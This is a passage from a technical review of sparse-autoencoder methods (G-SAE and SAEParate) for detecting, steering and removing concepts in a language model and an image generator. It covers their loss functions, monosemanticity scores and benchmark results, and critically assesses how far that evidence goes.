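A sigmoid function keeps every latent activation $f_i$ between 0 and 1. The label $y_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. For $m$ concepts, the conditioning loss is the binary cross-entropy

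$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[\, y_i \log f_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - f_i) \,\right] .$$

The first term is the same as in SAEmnesia's assignment loss. The second applies when the concept is absent and grows as the latent becomes more active. Härle and colleagues add this loss to the reconstruction loss with equal weight.

When training doubles the merged cat latent's response to both cats and dogs, the assignment loss improves but the binary cross-entropy gets worse. One cat and one dog together contribute 0.22 + 1.11 = 1.33 to the cross-entropy before the doubling and 0.06 + 1.63 = 1.69 after it.

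The second term also reduces the problem of coarse labels. When only whole passages of text are labeled, G-SAE gives every token the label of its passage. Common words such as "the" then appear with both labels, so the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel out. In SAEmnesia, an ordinary background patch gets only the upward push.

Härle and colleagues trained G-SAE on activations from Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They used 24,576 latents with $k$ = 2,048, so about one latent in 12 was active, compared with one in 640 in SAeUron. The 26 concepts were toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers.

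### A score for monosemanticity

A latent is monosemantic if it represents one concept and nothing else. To measure this, Härle and colleagues train a decision tree, a classifier that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, to detect a concept from the SAE's latents. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score combines three results:

- $p_0$ is the accuracy of the best single latent.
- $p_1$ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after the first has been taken out.
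- $q_i$ is the accuracy of a tree that can ask up to $i$ questions in a row. The tree grows until it is almost perfect, at $i = n$.

The score is

$$\text{FMS} = p_0 \times \frac{\text{local} + \text{global}}{2}, \qquad \text{local} = 2(p_0 - p_1), \qquad \text{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i - p_0) .$$

The local part is high if no other latent can replace the best one. The global part is high if adding more latents hardly improves the result. The score is 1 if the best latent detects the concept every time and, without it, the next best latent's accuracy is at chance ($p_1$ is 0.5). For a public SAE trained on Llama-3, the best latent had an accuracy of 0.75, the local part was 0.10 and the global part was 0.79, which gave a score of 0.34.

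The score detects feature splitting much better than latent sharing. In the earlier example with 20 objects, cats activate a cat latent and an animal latent, and dogs share the animal latent. Suppose half of the test pictures are cats and the rest are spread evenly over the other 19 objects. The cat latent is right every time, but without it the animal latent is still right 97% of the time, because it errs only on dogs. The score is therefore only 0.53.

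If the SAE had no cat latent and cats activated only the animal latent, the score would be 0.92, but suppressing that latent would also damage the representation of every dog. Evaluating concept removal would therefore require testing closely related concepts in addition to computing the score.

Low scores also need careful interpretation, because the score is 0.25 even when no latent carries any information about a concept. In that case, $p_0$ is 0.5, the local part is 0 and the global part is 1.

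### Results on text

G-SAE's average score is 0.52, compared with 0.27 for a plain SAE trained on the same data. The gain is largest for private information and smallest for toxicity.

| Concept | Plain SAE | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Private information | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is too broad for one latent and might work better if divided into narrower concepts, such as hate speech and profanity. G-SAE's second-best latent for toxicity responded only to swear words, which supports this.

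The reserved latents work well as detectors. For all 26 concepts, the best latent was the one assigned during training. These latents had an average accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the best latent for each concept in the plain SAE. The plain SAE needed 41 latents on average to match one assigned latent, and more than 750 for a few concepts, including user names and phone numbers.

The results are less encouraging for removal. G-SAE's average local part is 0.29, so accuracy falls from 0.86 to about 0.71 when the reserved latent is taken out. The next best latent is about as accurate as the plain SAE's best one. G-SAE adds a much better latent for each concept but does not remove the concept from the others, so suppressing the reserved latent could leave a good deal of the concept behind.

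G-SAE steers the model, changing what it writes, without a decoding step. It rescales the reserved latent's decoder direction to the length of the activation, then adds or subtracts a fraction of the result. Härle and colleagues measured success by averaging a score for the concept and a score for the quality of the writing.

| Task | No steering | Plain SAE | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
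| More Shakespearean style | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both at once | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Less private information | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

G-SAE beats the plain SAE on every task, but by much less than you might expect from its monosemanticity scores. Two methods that steer without an SAE reached 0.97 on toxicity, and one of them tied with G-SAE on the combined task. Härle and colleagues credit the gains partly to adjusting the steering strength according to how much of the concept is present. That can't explain the gains in the first two rows, where they steered a single concept and fixed the adjustment at 1.

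Like SAEmnesia, G-SAE can fine-tune an existing SAE. Härle and colleagues fine-tuned one on a few million tokens, compared with the 8.5 billion used to train the original. The score rose from 0.37 to 0.46 for Shakespearean style, from 0.42 to 0.49 for toxicity, and from 0.24 to 0.33 for private information. Reconstruction error also rose, from 0.002 to 0.003 for Shakespearean style and toxicity and to 0.008 for private information.

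Even when training penalizes a latent for activating in the absence of its concept, the latent can still respond to related concepts. G-SAE distinguishes user names from email addresses, which the plain SAE confuses, but its latents for first names and last names still respond weakly to each other's tokens. Härle and colleagues propose adding a loss to reduce correlations between latents, much as *SAEmnesia* proposes for similar objects.

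## SAEParate: training latents to differ between concepts

In SAEParate, Kim and colleagues use concept labels without assigning latents to specific concepts. Their training loss compares the latent activations of whole pictures and penalises overlap between pictures of different concepts. Pictures of one concept can still activate several latents, as long as pictures of other concepts activate different ones. The loss therefore directly penalises latent sharing between similar objects, such as cats and dogs, which SAEmnesia's losses don't do.

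SAEParate changes only the training loss and the encoder of SAeUron. It keeps the same two U-Net blocks, 20,480 latents with $k$ = 32, the importance score and the suppression rule, and it still adds back the reconstruction error after decoding.

### Pairs of denoising steps

Contrastive learning trains a network with a loss that raises the similarity between each example (the anchor) and others of the same kind (positives), and lowers its similarity to all other examples (negatives). Image methods often make positives by cropping or recolouring one picture in two ways. SAEParate gets them from the denoising process instead. For each concept, Kim and colleagues sort the feature maps by denoising step and pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.

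This pairing gives every feature map in a batch at least one positive. The loss also treats every other map with the same label as a positive, however far apart their denoising steps are. It therefore favours latents that stay active on cats throughout denoising, whereas the latents that SAeUron selects for a concept can change between steps.

### Pooling patches by attention

The SAE encodes one patch at a time, but the loss takes a single vector for each feature map. So SAEParate computes a weighted average of the latent activations across all patches, with more weight on the patches that contain the concept.

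The weights come from the generator's own cross-attention. Let $A_{p,w}$ be the attention from patch $p$ to token $w$ of the prompt, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads, and let $C$ be the tokens that name the concept. The weight of patch $p$ and the pooled vector $r$ are

$$\alpha_p = \frac{\sum_{w \in C} A_{p,w}}{\sum_{p'} \sum_{w \in C} A_{p',w}}, \qquad r = \sum_p \alpha_p\, z_p .$$

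Here $z_p$ holds the latent activations of patch $p$ before TopK. The weights add up to 1, and SAEParate computes them separately at each denoising step.

Suppose a cat covers 64 of the 256 patches, and the attention to "cat" is 0.6 on those patches and 0.05 on the rest. The cat's patches then have 38.4 of the 48 units of attention, so they make up 80% of the pooled vector, compared with 25% under a plain average.

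This reduces the problem of coarse labels in SAEmnesia, because a sofa behind the cat contributes only a little to the pooled vector.

### The contrastive loss

SAEParate rescales each pooled vector to length one, $u_i = r_i / \lVert r_i \rVert_2$, so that the product $u_i \cdot u_j$ is the cosine between two feature maps. If $P(i)$ is the set of positives for anchor $i$, the loss for that anchor is

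$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j / \tau)}{\sum_{m \neq i} \exp(u_i \cdot u_m / \tau)} .$$

The full contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LSC}}$, is the average over all anchors. The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, is 0.07.

Take a picture of a cat as the anchor, with one positive at a cosine of 0.9, a dog at 0.8 and a waterfall at 0.1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the positive's term gives

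$$\mathcal{L}_i = \log\left(1 + e^{-(0.9 - 0.8)/0.07} + e^{-(0.9 - 0.1)/0.07}\right) = \log(1 + 0.24 + 0.00001) \approx 0.21 .$$

If training lowers the dog's cosine to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.00006.

The low temperature gives the nearest negative the most weight. The loss pushes the dog away from the cat about 22,000 times as strongly as it pushes the waterfall away from the cat. It therefore mostly separates similar concepts, where latent sharing should do the most damage.

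The low temperature also makes the push weaken long before the overlap is gone. With both negatives at 0.5, the loss is already down to 0.007. The push lasts longer in practice because real batches contain many more negatives and not every positive will be as close as 0.9.

Because of the rescaling, doubling all activations leaves every cosine unchanged, so the SAE can't reduce the loss by making all its latents more active. In SAEmnesia, by contrast, doubling a cat latent's response to both cats and dogs lowers the assignment loss.

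The complete training loss adds the new term to the plain SAE's loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAEParate}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LSC}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 for the object SAE and 0.01 for the style SAE. For combinations of a style and an object, Kim and colleagues use a weighted version of the loss. They train with both terms from the start, so the SAE doesn't start with shared latents from a plain SAE, which can happen when SAEmnesia is fine-tuned from one.

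### Why the loss separates latents

A low cosine corresponds to separate latents only because ReLU prevents negative activations. The product $u_i \cdot u_j$ is a sum with one term per latent, and no term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if no latent is active in both pictures. If activations could be negative, positive and negative terms could cancel, and two pictures with a cosine of 0 could still share many latents.

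Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023), in *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, studied this kind of loss for vectors of length one with no negative entries and at least as many dimensions as classes. They found that the loss is lowest only when all examples of a class have the same vector and the vectors of different classes are at right angles. In an SAE, each object would then have its own set of latents, with no overlap between sets. An SAE with 20,480 latents could reserve 1,024 for each of the 20 objects.

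SAEParate can't reach this minimum exactly, because the SAE also has to reconstruct the rest of the picture. Grass can appear behind both cats and dogs, and every patch has some weight in the average, so a single grass latent would keep the cosine between the two animals above zero. Weighting by attention makes this effect small, so the loss pushes the SAE less strongly toward learning separate grass latents for cats and dogs.

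The loss also treats everything except the label as noise. In the style SAE, a Cubist cat and a Cubist dog are positives, so the contrastive term pushes their latents to be identical, while accurate reconstruction requires different latents. This conflict may be one reason the best weight for styles is a tenth of the weight for objects.

In the two-animal case, the parts dictionary has an animal latent that cats and dogs share and one latent specific to each, so their activations have a cosine of 0.5. In the merged dictionary, the cat latent activates at 1.41 on cats and 0.71 on dogs, and the dog latent does the reverse, so the cosine is 0.8. If the encoder learns to keep each merged latent inactive on the other animal, the cosine drops to 0, and this version has the lowest loss of the three.

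OrtSAE's penalty instead favours the parts dictionary, because it compares the directions that latents add, whereas SAEParate compares the pictures on which latents are active. In this example, SAEParate moves the SAE away from the three features that the generator uses and towards latents that are easier to suppress separately. This effect is weak once the cosine is down to 0.5, so a trained SAE may still contain some shared parts.

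### A deeper encoder

In a plain SAE, each latent's activation is a weighted sum of the input followed by ReLU. This limits which patches a latent can pick out. For example, no such latent can be active on patches with exactly one of two features and inactive on patches with neither or both. SAEParate adds a hidden layer:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_2\,\mathrm{GeLU}\left(W_1 (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_1\right) + b_2\right)$$

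$W_1$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, and $W_2$ has one row per latent. GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input $v$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $v$, so it leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones almost to zero.

With $d$ = 1,280, the extra layer has about 1.6 million weights, which makes the SAE 3% larger. Kim and colleagues also tried hidden layers with ReLU and with no nonlinearity, and found that GeLU removed targets best with similar retention. The version with no nonlinearity is a useful control for the extra weights, since two linear layers in a row can compute only what a single one can.

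The decoder stays linear, so suppression works exactly as it does in SAeUron.

### Results on objects and styles

Kim and colleagues trained the object SAE for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and the style SAE for 20, compared with 5 and 10 in SAeUron. To check whether longer training explains the difference, they also trained SAeUron's SAEs for as long as their own.

| Task | Method | Epochs | UA | IRA | CRA | Average |
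|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | SAeUron, published | 5 | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| Objects | SAeUron, re-run | 5 | 77.35 | 95.68 | 95.20 | 89.41 |
| Objects | SAeUron, longer training | 40 | 75.98 | 95.49 | 94.45 | 88.64 |
| Objects | SAEParate | 40 | 95.20 | 95.91 | 94.26 | 95.12 |
| Styles | SAeUron, published | 10 | 95.80 | 99.10 | 99.40 | 98.10 |
| Styles | SAeUron, re-run | 10 | 96.30 | 98.86 | 97.40 | 97.52 |
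| Styles | SAeUron, longer training | 20 | 96.90 | 98.76 | 97.80 | 97.82 |
| Styles | SAEParate | 20 | 99.60 | 99.24 | 98.30 | 99.05 |

Longer training slightly lowers SAeUron's scores on objects and slightly raises its average on styles, so it doesn't account for SAEParate's lead.

Nearly all of the gain on objects is in UA, which rises by 16 to 19 points depending on the baseline, while IRA rises by less than half a point. CRA is lower than in all three SAeUron runs, though only 0.2 points lower than in the run trained for 40 epochs. On styles, SAeUron's published CRA is 1.1 points higher than SAEParate's, but this lead disappears in both of Kim and colleagues' own SAeUron runs.

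SAEParate removes far more of the target with about the same damage to other concepts. This is a better trade-off, since stronger suppression usually does more damage. The method targets latent sharing, and although less sharing should mainly improve IRA, it could also produce this result. So could less feature splitting. The averages can't distinguish the two explanations, and they can't show how much removing cats still affects dogs.

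SAEParate must have a higher average UA than SAeUron on the five objects where SAeUron does worst. SAeUron's average UA on those objects is only 33%. SAEParate's failure rate over all 20 objects is 4.8%, so even if every failure fell on those five, its average UA on them would be about 81%.

The tuned settings are also much milder. SAEParate suppresses one to four latents per object, 2.4 on average, compared with about 15 in SAeUron. Its multipliers are between −0.1 and −1 for 18 of the 20 objects; the other two are flames at −5 and jellyfish at −10. SAeUron's multipliers are between −5 and −30.

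For cats, dogs and towers, SAEParate suppresses two latents with a multiplier of −0.1. If a latent's average activation on the target is 2, the suppression rule turns an activation of 4 into −0.8, which is close to switching the latent off. In Cywiński and Deja's tests of SAeUron, switching off up to 30 latents never raised UA above 8.7% for these three objects. Unless the average activations in SAEParate are very large, its selected latents must represent much more of each object than SAeUron's do, which suggests less feature splitting.

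SAEParate averages 97.09% across both tasks, compared with 94.03% for SAeUron and 92.43% for SalUn, the weight-editing method. Its lead over SalUn comes mostly from styles. On objects, SalUn averages 94.28%, less than a percentage point behind SAEParate, with better retention but a lower UA. SAEParate's FID is 63.98, slightly worse than the 62.15 that Kim and colleagues list for SAeUron.

### Measuring the overlap

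Kim and colleagues measure separation in several ways. The most direct is to count the selected latents that each pair of objects shares. In their main comparison, this count falls to zero for every pair shown. For the full set of 20 objects, they report considerably less overlap than in SAeUron.

Part of this drop may come from selecting fewer latents. Two groups of 15 latents give 225 pairs that could match, while two groups of 2.4 give about six. If the counts use the tuned settings, SAEParate would have fewer shared latents even if its SAE did not separate concepts any better.

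Kim and colleagues also compare decoder directions. For each pair of objects, they take the highest cosine similarity between a selected latent of one and a selected latent of the other, and find that it falls substantially. If it were high, suppressing one object's latent could still damage the other object where the two overlap in a patch. The maximum also tends to fall when fewer latents are selected for each object, so this result has the same weakness as the count.

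The remaining measures use the centroid of each concept, which is the average of its latent activations. The cluster rate is based on using these centroids to assign each sample to a concept, so a rate of 1.00 means every sample is assigned to its own concept. It rises from 0.93 in a plain SAE to 1.00 in SAEParate. The centroid margin is the centroid similarity from the Matryoshka comparison, so lower is better, despite the name. It falls from 0.73 to 0.06.

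The plain SAE's cluster rate of 0.93 is already high, even though its centroids are very similar. Its latents mostly distinguish the objects, but the differences are small compared with what the objects have in common. SAEParate removes most of the common part.

Kim and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the object from a few latents. They used the one or two latents with the highest importance scores for each object, or at most 20 or 40 latents in total. The probes worked well with only one SAEParate latent per object, and did worse with SAeUron's latents even when given more of them. SAEParate's top latents therefore hold more information about their objects than SAeUron's do. As with the similar test in *SAEmnesia*, this doesn't show that the other latents hold no information about those objects.

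### What each part contributes

Kim and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately by training several versions of the object SAE on the same one-eighth of the prompts used in the Matryoshka comparison.

| Version | UA | IRA | CRA | Average | Cluster rate | Centroid margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 58.14 | 96.74 | 97.45 | 84.11 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.82 | 95.23 | 91.55 | 90.20 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
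| GeLU encoder only | 47.55 | 96.69 | 97.53 | 80.59 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Both, without attention weights | 79.41 | 97.28 | 95.56 | 90.75 | – | – |
| Both (SAEParate) | 95.59 | 96.48 | 93.46 | 95.18 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The loss and the encoder depend on each other. The encoder alone lowers UA by more than ten points, so a more flexible SAE is better for removal only if the loss trains it to separate concepts. The loss alone raises UA by 26 points but barely changes the centroid margin. Together they raise UA by 37 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects.

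The centroid margin also fails to predict removal for the encoder-only version. Its centroids are less similar than those of the plain SAE or the loss-only version, but it removes objects worst of all.

Without the attention weights, every patch counts equally, and UA falls from 95.59% to 79.41%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to backgrounds and other objects, which enter the pooled vector and weaken the signal about the concept. The version without weights retains other concepts slightly better, by 0.8 points in IRA and 2.1 in CRA, but these gains are much smaller than the loss in removal.

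UA is also lower without attention weights than with only the contrastive loss and the plain encoder. The deeper encoder apparently helps little when most of the pooled vector represents the background.

### The cost in reconstruction

Separating the concepts makes reconstruction worse. Kim and colleagues compared SAEs trained for 20,000 steps on the reduced set of prompts. The share of variance left unexplained was 0.172 in the plain SAE and 0.217 in SAEParate, about a quarter higher.

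SAEParate adds the error back after decoding, so the error shouldn't damage pictures directly, but any part of the cat in the unexplained 21.7% is not suppressed. SAEParate's high UA suggests that this part is rarely enough to make the object recognisable.

Kim and colleagues also report CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its caption. They see no clear loss of image quality, since the score is 29.32 for SAEParate and 29.16 for the plain SAE. But CLIPScore is a weak test of image quality, because a picture can match its caption and still have visible faults.

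### How much the cluster measures prove

The cluster rate and the centroid margin are close to what the contrastive loss optimises. At the minimum that Kini and colleagues describe, every example coincides with the centroid of its class and different centroids are at right angles, which would give a cluster rate of 1.00 and a centroid margin of 0. SAEParate's values of 1.00 and 0.06 mean that training achieved its objective, but they aren't independent evidence that removal is more precise.

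Kim and colleagues also compute the clusters on the prompts they use for the importance scores. Apart from the style phrase, these are the same 80 sentences per object that supply the training data. The SAEs in the ablation saw only an eighth of the usual prompts, so their separation probably extends to new sentences. The benchmark scores are still the better test, because they come from prompts kept out of training and the classifiers use only the finished pictures.

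### Comparing labelled with unlabelled training

The comparison with SAeUron is also uneven, because SAEParate trains its SAE with concept labels and SAeUron doesn't. In the ablation, adding the contrastive loss, which uses the labels, to the plain encoder gives a little over half of the full improvement in the average. The rest requires both the deeper encoder and the labels, because the deeper encoder makes results worse without the contrastive loss.

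SAEmnesia is a fairer comparison because it also uses labels. On objects, SAEParate's UA is only half a point higher than SAEmnesia's published score, well within SAEmnesia's variation between random seeds. SAEParate's IRA is 4.5 points higher and its CRA is 5.8 points higher. We would expect better retention from a loss that discourages latents from being active on other concepts.

SAEParate has better published scores than SAEmnesia, but the two were tested in different set-ups, and SAeUron, the baseline for both, scored much lower in SAEmnesia's. Compared with SAeUron in the same paper, SAEmnesia raises IRA by 5.8 points and CRA by 14.3, while SAEParate raises IRA by 0.2 and lowers CRA by 0.9. By that comparison SAEmnesia improves retention more, although its lower baseline also left more room to improve. The scores therefore don't show which way of using labels is better.

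The need for labeled training pictures also limits where SAEParate applies, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, although the method doesn't need a reserved latent for each concept.

### Where the separation comes from

The contrastive loss separates the centroids only when the encoder is nonlinear. The objects may already have been separate in the generator's activations, or the encoder may have created the separation. Kim and colleagues don't test this directly, so any answer is an inference from their other results.

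The information that distinguishes the objects must be in the activations, since the SAE has no other input. The plain SAE's cluster rate of 0.93 suggests that much of it is easy to extract, but it is unclear how the generator represents it. The generator might have features specific to cats that the deeper encoder can isolate and a single linear layer can't. Or it might represent cats and dogs mostly with the same features, and the encoder might work like a classifier that recognises the animal and then activates a separate set of latents for it.

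In the second case, the SAE could have one latent for cat fur and another for dog fur with the same decoder direction. The two animals would share no latents and their centroids would be at right angles, yet the generator would use a single fur feature for both. The lower cosines between decoder directions are evidence against this, because exact copies would have a cosine of 1. But these cosines cover only the few latents selected for each object, and copies could exist among the rest.

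Theory doesn't rule out the second case either. Kini and colleagues' proof assumes the vectors can take any value, so it would also hold for meaningless labels. A flexible enough encoder could separate two random halves of the cat pictures it was trained on.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) studies a less flexible network, a classifier whose hidden layer has the same form as a plain SAE's encoder. It proves that each class's features line up in one direction, at right angles to those of other classes, when the inputs are "orthogonally separable". This roughly means that the classes already point in different directions. The plain encoder's centroid margin of 0.71 suggests that Stable Diffusion's activations don't meet this condition, but the evidence is weak because the SAE, unlike the classifier, must also reconstruct its input.

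For removing cats, it may not matter which explanation is right, as long as the latent for cat fur stays inactive on dogs. It matters more for anyone who wants to use the latents to understand the generator, and for unlabelled concepts, which the encoder hasn't been trained to tell apart. Training the same SAE with shuffled labels would help to distinguish the explanations. If the centroids moved apart just as far on new pictures of the real objects, the labels couldn't be the reason. If they moved apart only on the training pictures, the encoder would have memorised the groups, and SAEParate's separation on new prompts would have to come from differences that the generator itself represents.

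## Harder removal tests: combinations, subclasses and unseen styles

When the target is cats, most of the 19 retained objects have little in common with cats, so average retention is a weak test for latent sharing. Kim and colleagues also tested SAEParate on targets whose closest neighbours share most of their features: one object in one style, one breed of dog, and male but not female nudity. They also removed styles absent from the SAE's training data, removed several objects in turn, and reworded the prompts.

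### One object in one style

Zhang and colleagues designed the first of these tests and chose 50 style–object pairs for it, such as "Dogs in Cartoon style". Removing that pair should leave dogs in other styles and other objects in Cartoon style unchanged. The test has four scores:

- Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of pictures for the target prompt in which the classifiers find neither the target object nor the target style.
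- Style consistency (SC) is the accuracy on prompts with the same style but another object, such as "Flowers in Cartoon style".
- Object consistency (OC) is the accuracy on prompts with the same object but another style, such as "Dogs in Monet style".
- Unrelated prompting (UP) is the accuracy on all other prompts.

With 20 objects and 50 styles, each target leaves 19 pairs that share its style (SC), 49 that share its object (OC) and 931 that share neither (UP). If removing cartoon dogs also destroyed every other dog and every other cartoon, a single average over these 999 pairs would fall by only about seven points.

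UA is stricter here than for single concepts, because the removal counts as failed if the generator draws a watercolour dog instead of a cartoon dog. The highest score to expect is also a little lower, since UA would be 93.1% if both classifiers guessed uniformly at random after a perfect removal.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for dogs and one for Cartoon style. Suppressing both removes the target but damages every other dog and every other cartoon. A precise removal needs a latent that is active only when both features are present. A plain encoder can produce one. If $s_d$ and $s_c$ are the strengths of the dog and cartoon features in a patch, each either 0 or 1, then

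$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_d + s_c - 1)$$

is 1 on cartoon dogs and 0 on everything else. Sparse training sometimes produces such latents, like the one for blue squares, but it has no particular reason to produce them for the pairs that somebody wants to remove.

### Giving close negatives more weight

For this test, Kim and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the object block, up.1.1, and changed SAEParate's contrastive loss so that it works on pairs. Two feature maps are positives only if they have the same object and the same style. Negatives that share exactly one of the two count four times as much as the others. With $w_{im} = 4$ for those negatives and $w_{im} = 1$ for everything else, the loss for anchor $i$ is

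$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot u_j / \tau)}{\sum_{m \neq i} w_{im} \exp(u_i \cdot u_m / \tau)} .$$

Take a cartoon dog as the anchor, with a positive at a cosine of 0.9 and a cartoon flower at 0.8. Without the weight, the loss is $\log(1 + 0.24) \approx 0.21$. With it, the loss is

$$\log(1 + 4 \times 0.24) \approx 0.67 ,$$

and training pushes the flower away about 2.5 times as strongly. The effect is the same as if the flower's cosine were 0.1 higher than it is, so the push also continues until the two pictures are further apart.

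The loss uses only the 50 target pairs as anchors and the other 950 only as negatives, so it separates each target from everything else but doesn't separate the retained pairs from one another. Target pairs make up a twentieth of all pairs, but Kim and colleagues raised their share to at least a fifth of every batch. They also doubled $k$ to 64 and gave the contrastive loss a weight of 1, ten times its weight in the object SAE. They don't report versions without these changes, so it's unclear how much each one contributes.

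### Results on pairs

| Method | UA | SC | OC | UP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.42 | 4.88 | 14.72 | 84.38 | 48.85 |
| SalUn | 42.21 | 62.45 | 70.93 | 87.28 | 65.72 |
| SAeUron | 63.00 | 16.98 | 75.84 | 71.90 | 56.93 |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.00 | 59.58 | 11.18 | 54.60 | 51.59 |
| SAEParate | 94.11 | 93.49 | 91.66 | 98.82 | 94.52 |

SAEParate averages 94.52%, almost 29 points above the next best method, SalUn, at 65.72%. On single objects, the two methods were less than a point apart. ESD removes the target about as well as SAEParate but destroys nearly everything that shares the target's style or object. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ESD's training on a single prompt, which can't define where the removal should stop.

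SAeUron mostly damages the style, with an SC of 16.98% and an OC of 75.84%. Its importance score may explain the difference. A Cartoon latent is active on 19 of the other 999 pairs and a dog latent on 49, so the Cartoon latent looks slightly more specific to cartoon dogs. If these are the only two latents active on the target, and they are equally active, they score 0.49 and 0.48. Selecting only the top latent would then suppress Cartoon style everywhere and leave the dog in place, which would also fit SAeUron's low UA.

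The comparison with the weight-editing methods is uneven because Zhang and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for single styles and objects, while Kim and colleagues tuned the number of latents and the suppression multiplier separately for each pair. But the tuning accounts for only a small part of SAEParate's lead. With one multiplier of −7 and one selection threshold for all pairs, SAEParate still scored 94.4% on UA and 84.6% on both SC and OC. These three scores average 87.9%, compared with 93.1% with per-pair tuning and 58.5% for SalUn.

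Pairs need stronger suppression than single objects. Their tuned multipliers range from −1 to −11, whereas most multipliers for single objects are between −0.1 and −1. Removal suppresses two to five latents for 47 of the 50 pairs and 11 to 13 for the other three. In the test with common settings, weakening the multiplier to −1 lowered UA to about 60% and raised SC and OC to only 88%.

### How much the SAEmnesia score reflects the adaptation

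SAEmnesia wasn't designed to remove pairs, so Kim and colleagues adapted it. They treated each pair as a single concept with its own latent and trained the SAE from scratch without the decorrelation loss. They then tuned the multiplier for each target, as they did for SAEParate.

Training from scratch and leaving out decorrelation probably did little harm by themselves. When *SAEmnesia* made both changes in its own tests on single objects, the average fell from 91.51% to 88.93%. Training from scratch seems to depend much more on the labels. In the same tests, also dropping the style labels lowered the average to 66.82%. The adaptation keeps the style information but merges it with the object into one label per pair, a kind of label that *SAEmnesia* does not test.

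Merged labels work badly with the assignment loss because the loss doesn't penalise a latent for being active when its concept is absent. The latent for cartoon dogs can therefore respond to all dogs, and the OC of 11.18% suggests that this is roughly what happened. SAEParate's weighted loss penalises this kind of confusion between similar concepts. A penalty for activating when the concept is absent, like the one in G-SAE, might have helped SAEmnesia too.

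A simpler adaptation, which Kim and colleagues didn't try, would be to suppress SAEmnesia's existing latents for dogs and Cartoon style only when both are active. This would keep the original labels and training. The score of 51.59% is good evidence that giving every pair its own latent doesn't work with this loss, but it is weak evidence about how well SAEmnesia's separate object and style latents could remove a pair.

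### Reworded prompts

UnlearnCanvas uses the same sentence template for every picture, so a method could do well on the benchmark and still fail when a user words the prompt differently. Kim and colleagues therefore reworded the prompts for the pair test by changing the template, replacing object names with synonyms and describing the styles in ordinary language.

UA fell from 86.2% to 81.3%, so failed removals rose by about a third, from 13.8% to 18.7% of pictures. SC and OC changed by no more than 0.2 points. New wording therefore makes the target more likely to survive but doesn't further damage its neighbours. The starting UA is lower than in the main test because these SAEs were trained on only an eighth of the usual prompts.

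The published scores combine all three kinds of rewording, so small drops for two kinds could hide a large drop for the third. Kim and colleagues also tested only SAEParate, so the result doesn't show whether labelled training makes removal more or less sensitive to wording than SAeUron's unlabelled training does.

### One breed of dog

Labelling every pair or every breed takes work, and someone who wants to remove one breed may not care how the others differ. To test whether coarser labels are enough, Kim and colleagues removed Golden Retrievers using only two labels, "forget" for pictures of Golden Retrievers and "retain" for pictures of 13 other breeds.

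| Method | Golden Retrievers removed | Other breeds retained |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 75.0 | 33.1 |
| TRUST | 100.0 | 68.8 |
| SAEParate | 100.0 | 77.2 |

TRUST fine-tunes the cross-attention weights that matter most for the target. SAEParate removes the breed as completely as TRUST and retains the other breeds somewhat better. It does much better than SAeUron on both measures, and it lowers the FID on dog pictures from 214.15 to 112.34 (lower is better).

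This is the most direct evidence that separate latents protect close relatives of a target. All the breeds share general dog features, so a method that suppressed those features would have ruined the 13 other breeds too. Still, after SAEParate removed the Golden Retriever, the classifier failed to recognize more than a fifth of the pictures of other breeds. It may also miss some of them without any removal, but Kim and colleagues give no score for the unmodified generator. The test also covers only one target breed.

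Two labels are enough because they determine which pictures the loss pulls together and which it pushes apart. The 13 retained breeds all count as positives for one another, so the contrastive term pushes their latent activations to be alike, while reconstruction preserves some of the differences. This is harmless if Golden Retrievers are the only target. But the SAE would be poorly suited to removing poodles later, because its training discouraged separating them from the other retained breeds.

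### Male and female nudity

Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and removed "naked woman" and "naked man" as separate targets, whereas most work on removing nudity treats it as one concept. They generated pictures from sexual prompts in the I2P collection and counted exposed breasts and genitalia with an automatic detector. In the original model's pictures, the detector found 340 female instances and 14 male ones.

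When the target was "naked woman", SAEParate reduced female detections by 73.8% and SAeUron reduced them by 25.6%, and both left at least 14 male detections. When the target was "naked man", SAEParate left no male detections and SAeUron left 15. Female detections, which should have stayed the same, fell to 78.2% of the original number with SAEParate and 71.2% with SAeUron.

The male scores are based on only 14 detections in the original pictures, so a difference of one detection changes them by seven points. The female scores are more reliable. They show a clear gain in removal over SAeUron in this set-up, though SAeUron did far better than it does here in Cywiński and Deja's test, which treated nudity as a single concept.

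### Styles absent from training

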